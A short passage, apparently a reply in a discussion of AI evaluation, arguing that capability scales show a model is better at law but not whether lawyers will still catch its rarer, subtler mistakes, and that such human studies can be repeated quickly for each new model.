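This reply is convincing for measuring ability but weaker for predicting outcomes. A scale can show that a new model is better at law, but not whether lawyers will still catch its mistakes, which may be fewer and harder to spot. That has to be measured again with people, but it need not take long. The medical study collected all its data in less than eight weeks, so a health service could repeat it for each major model it planned to offer.
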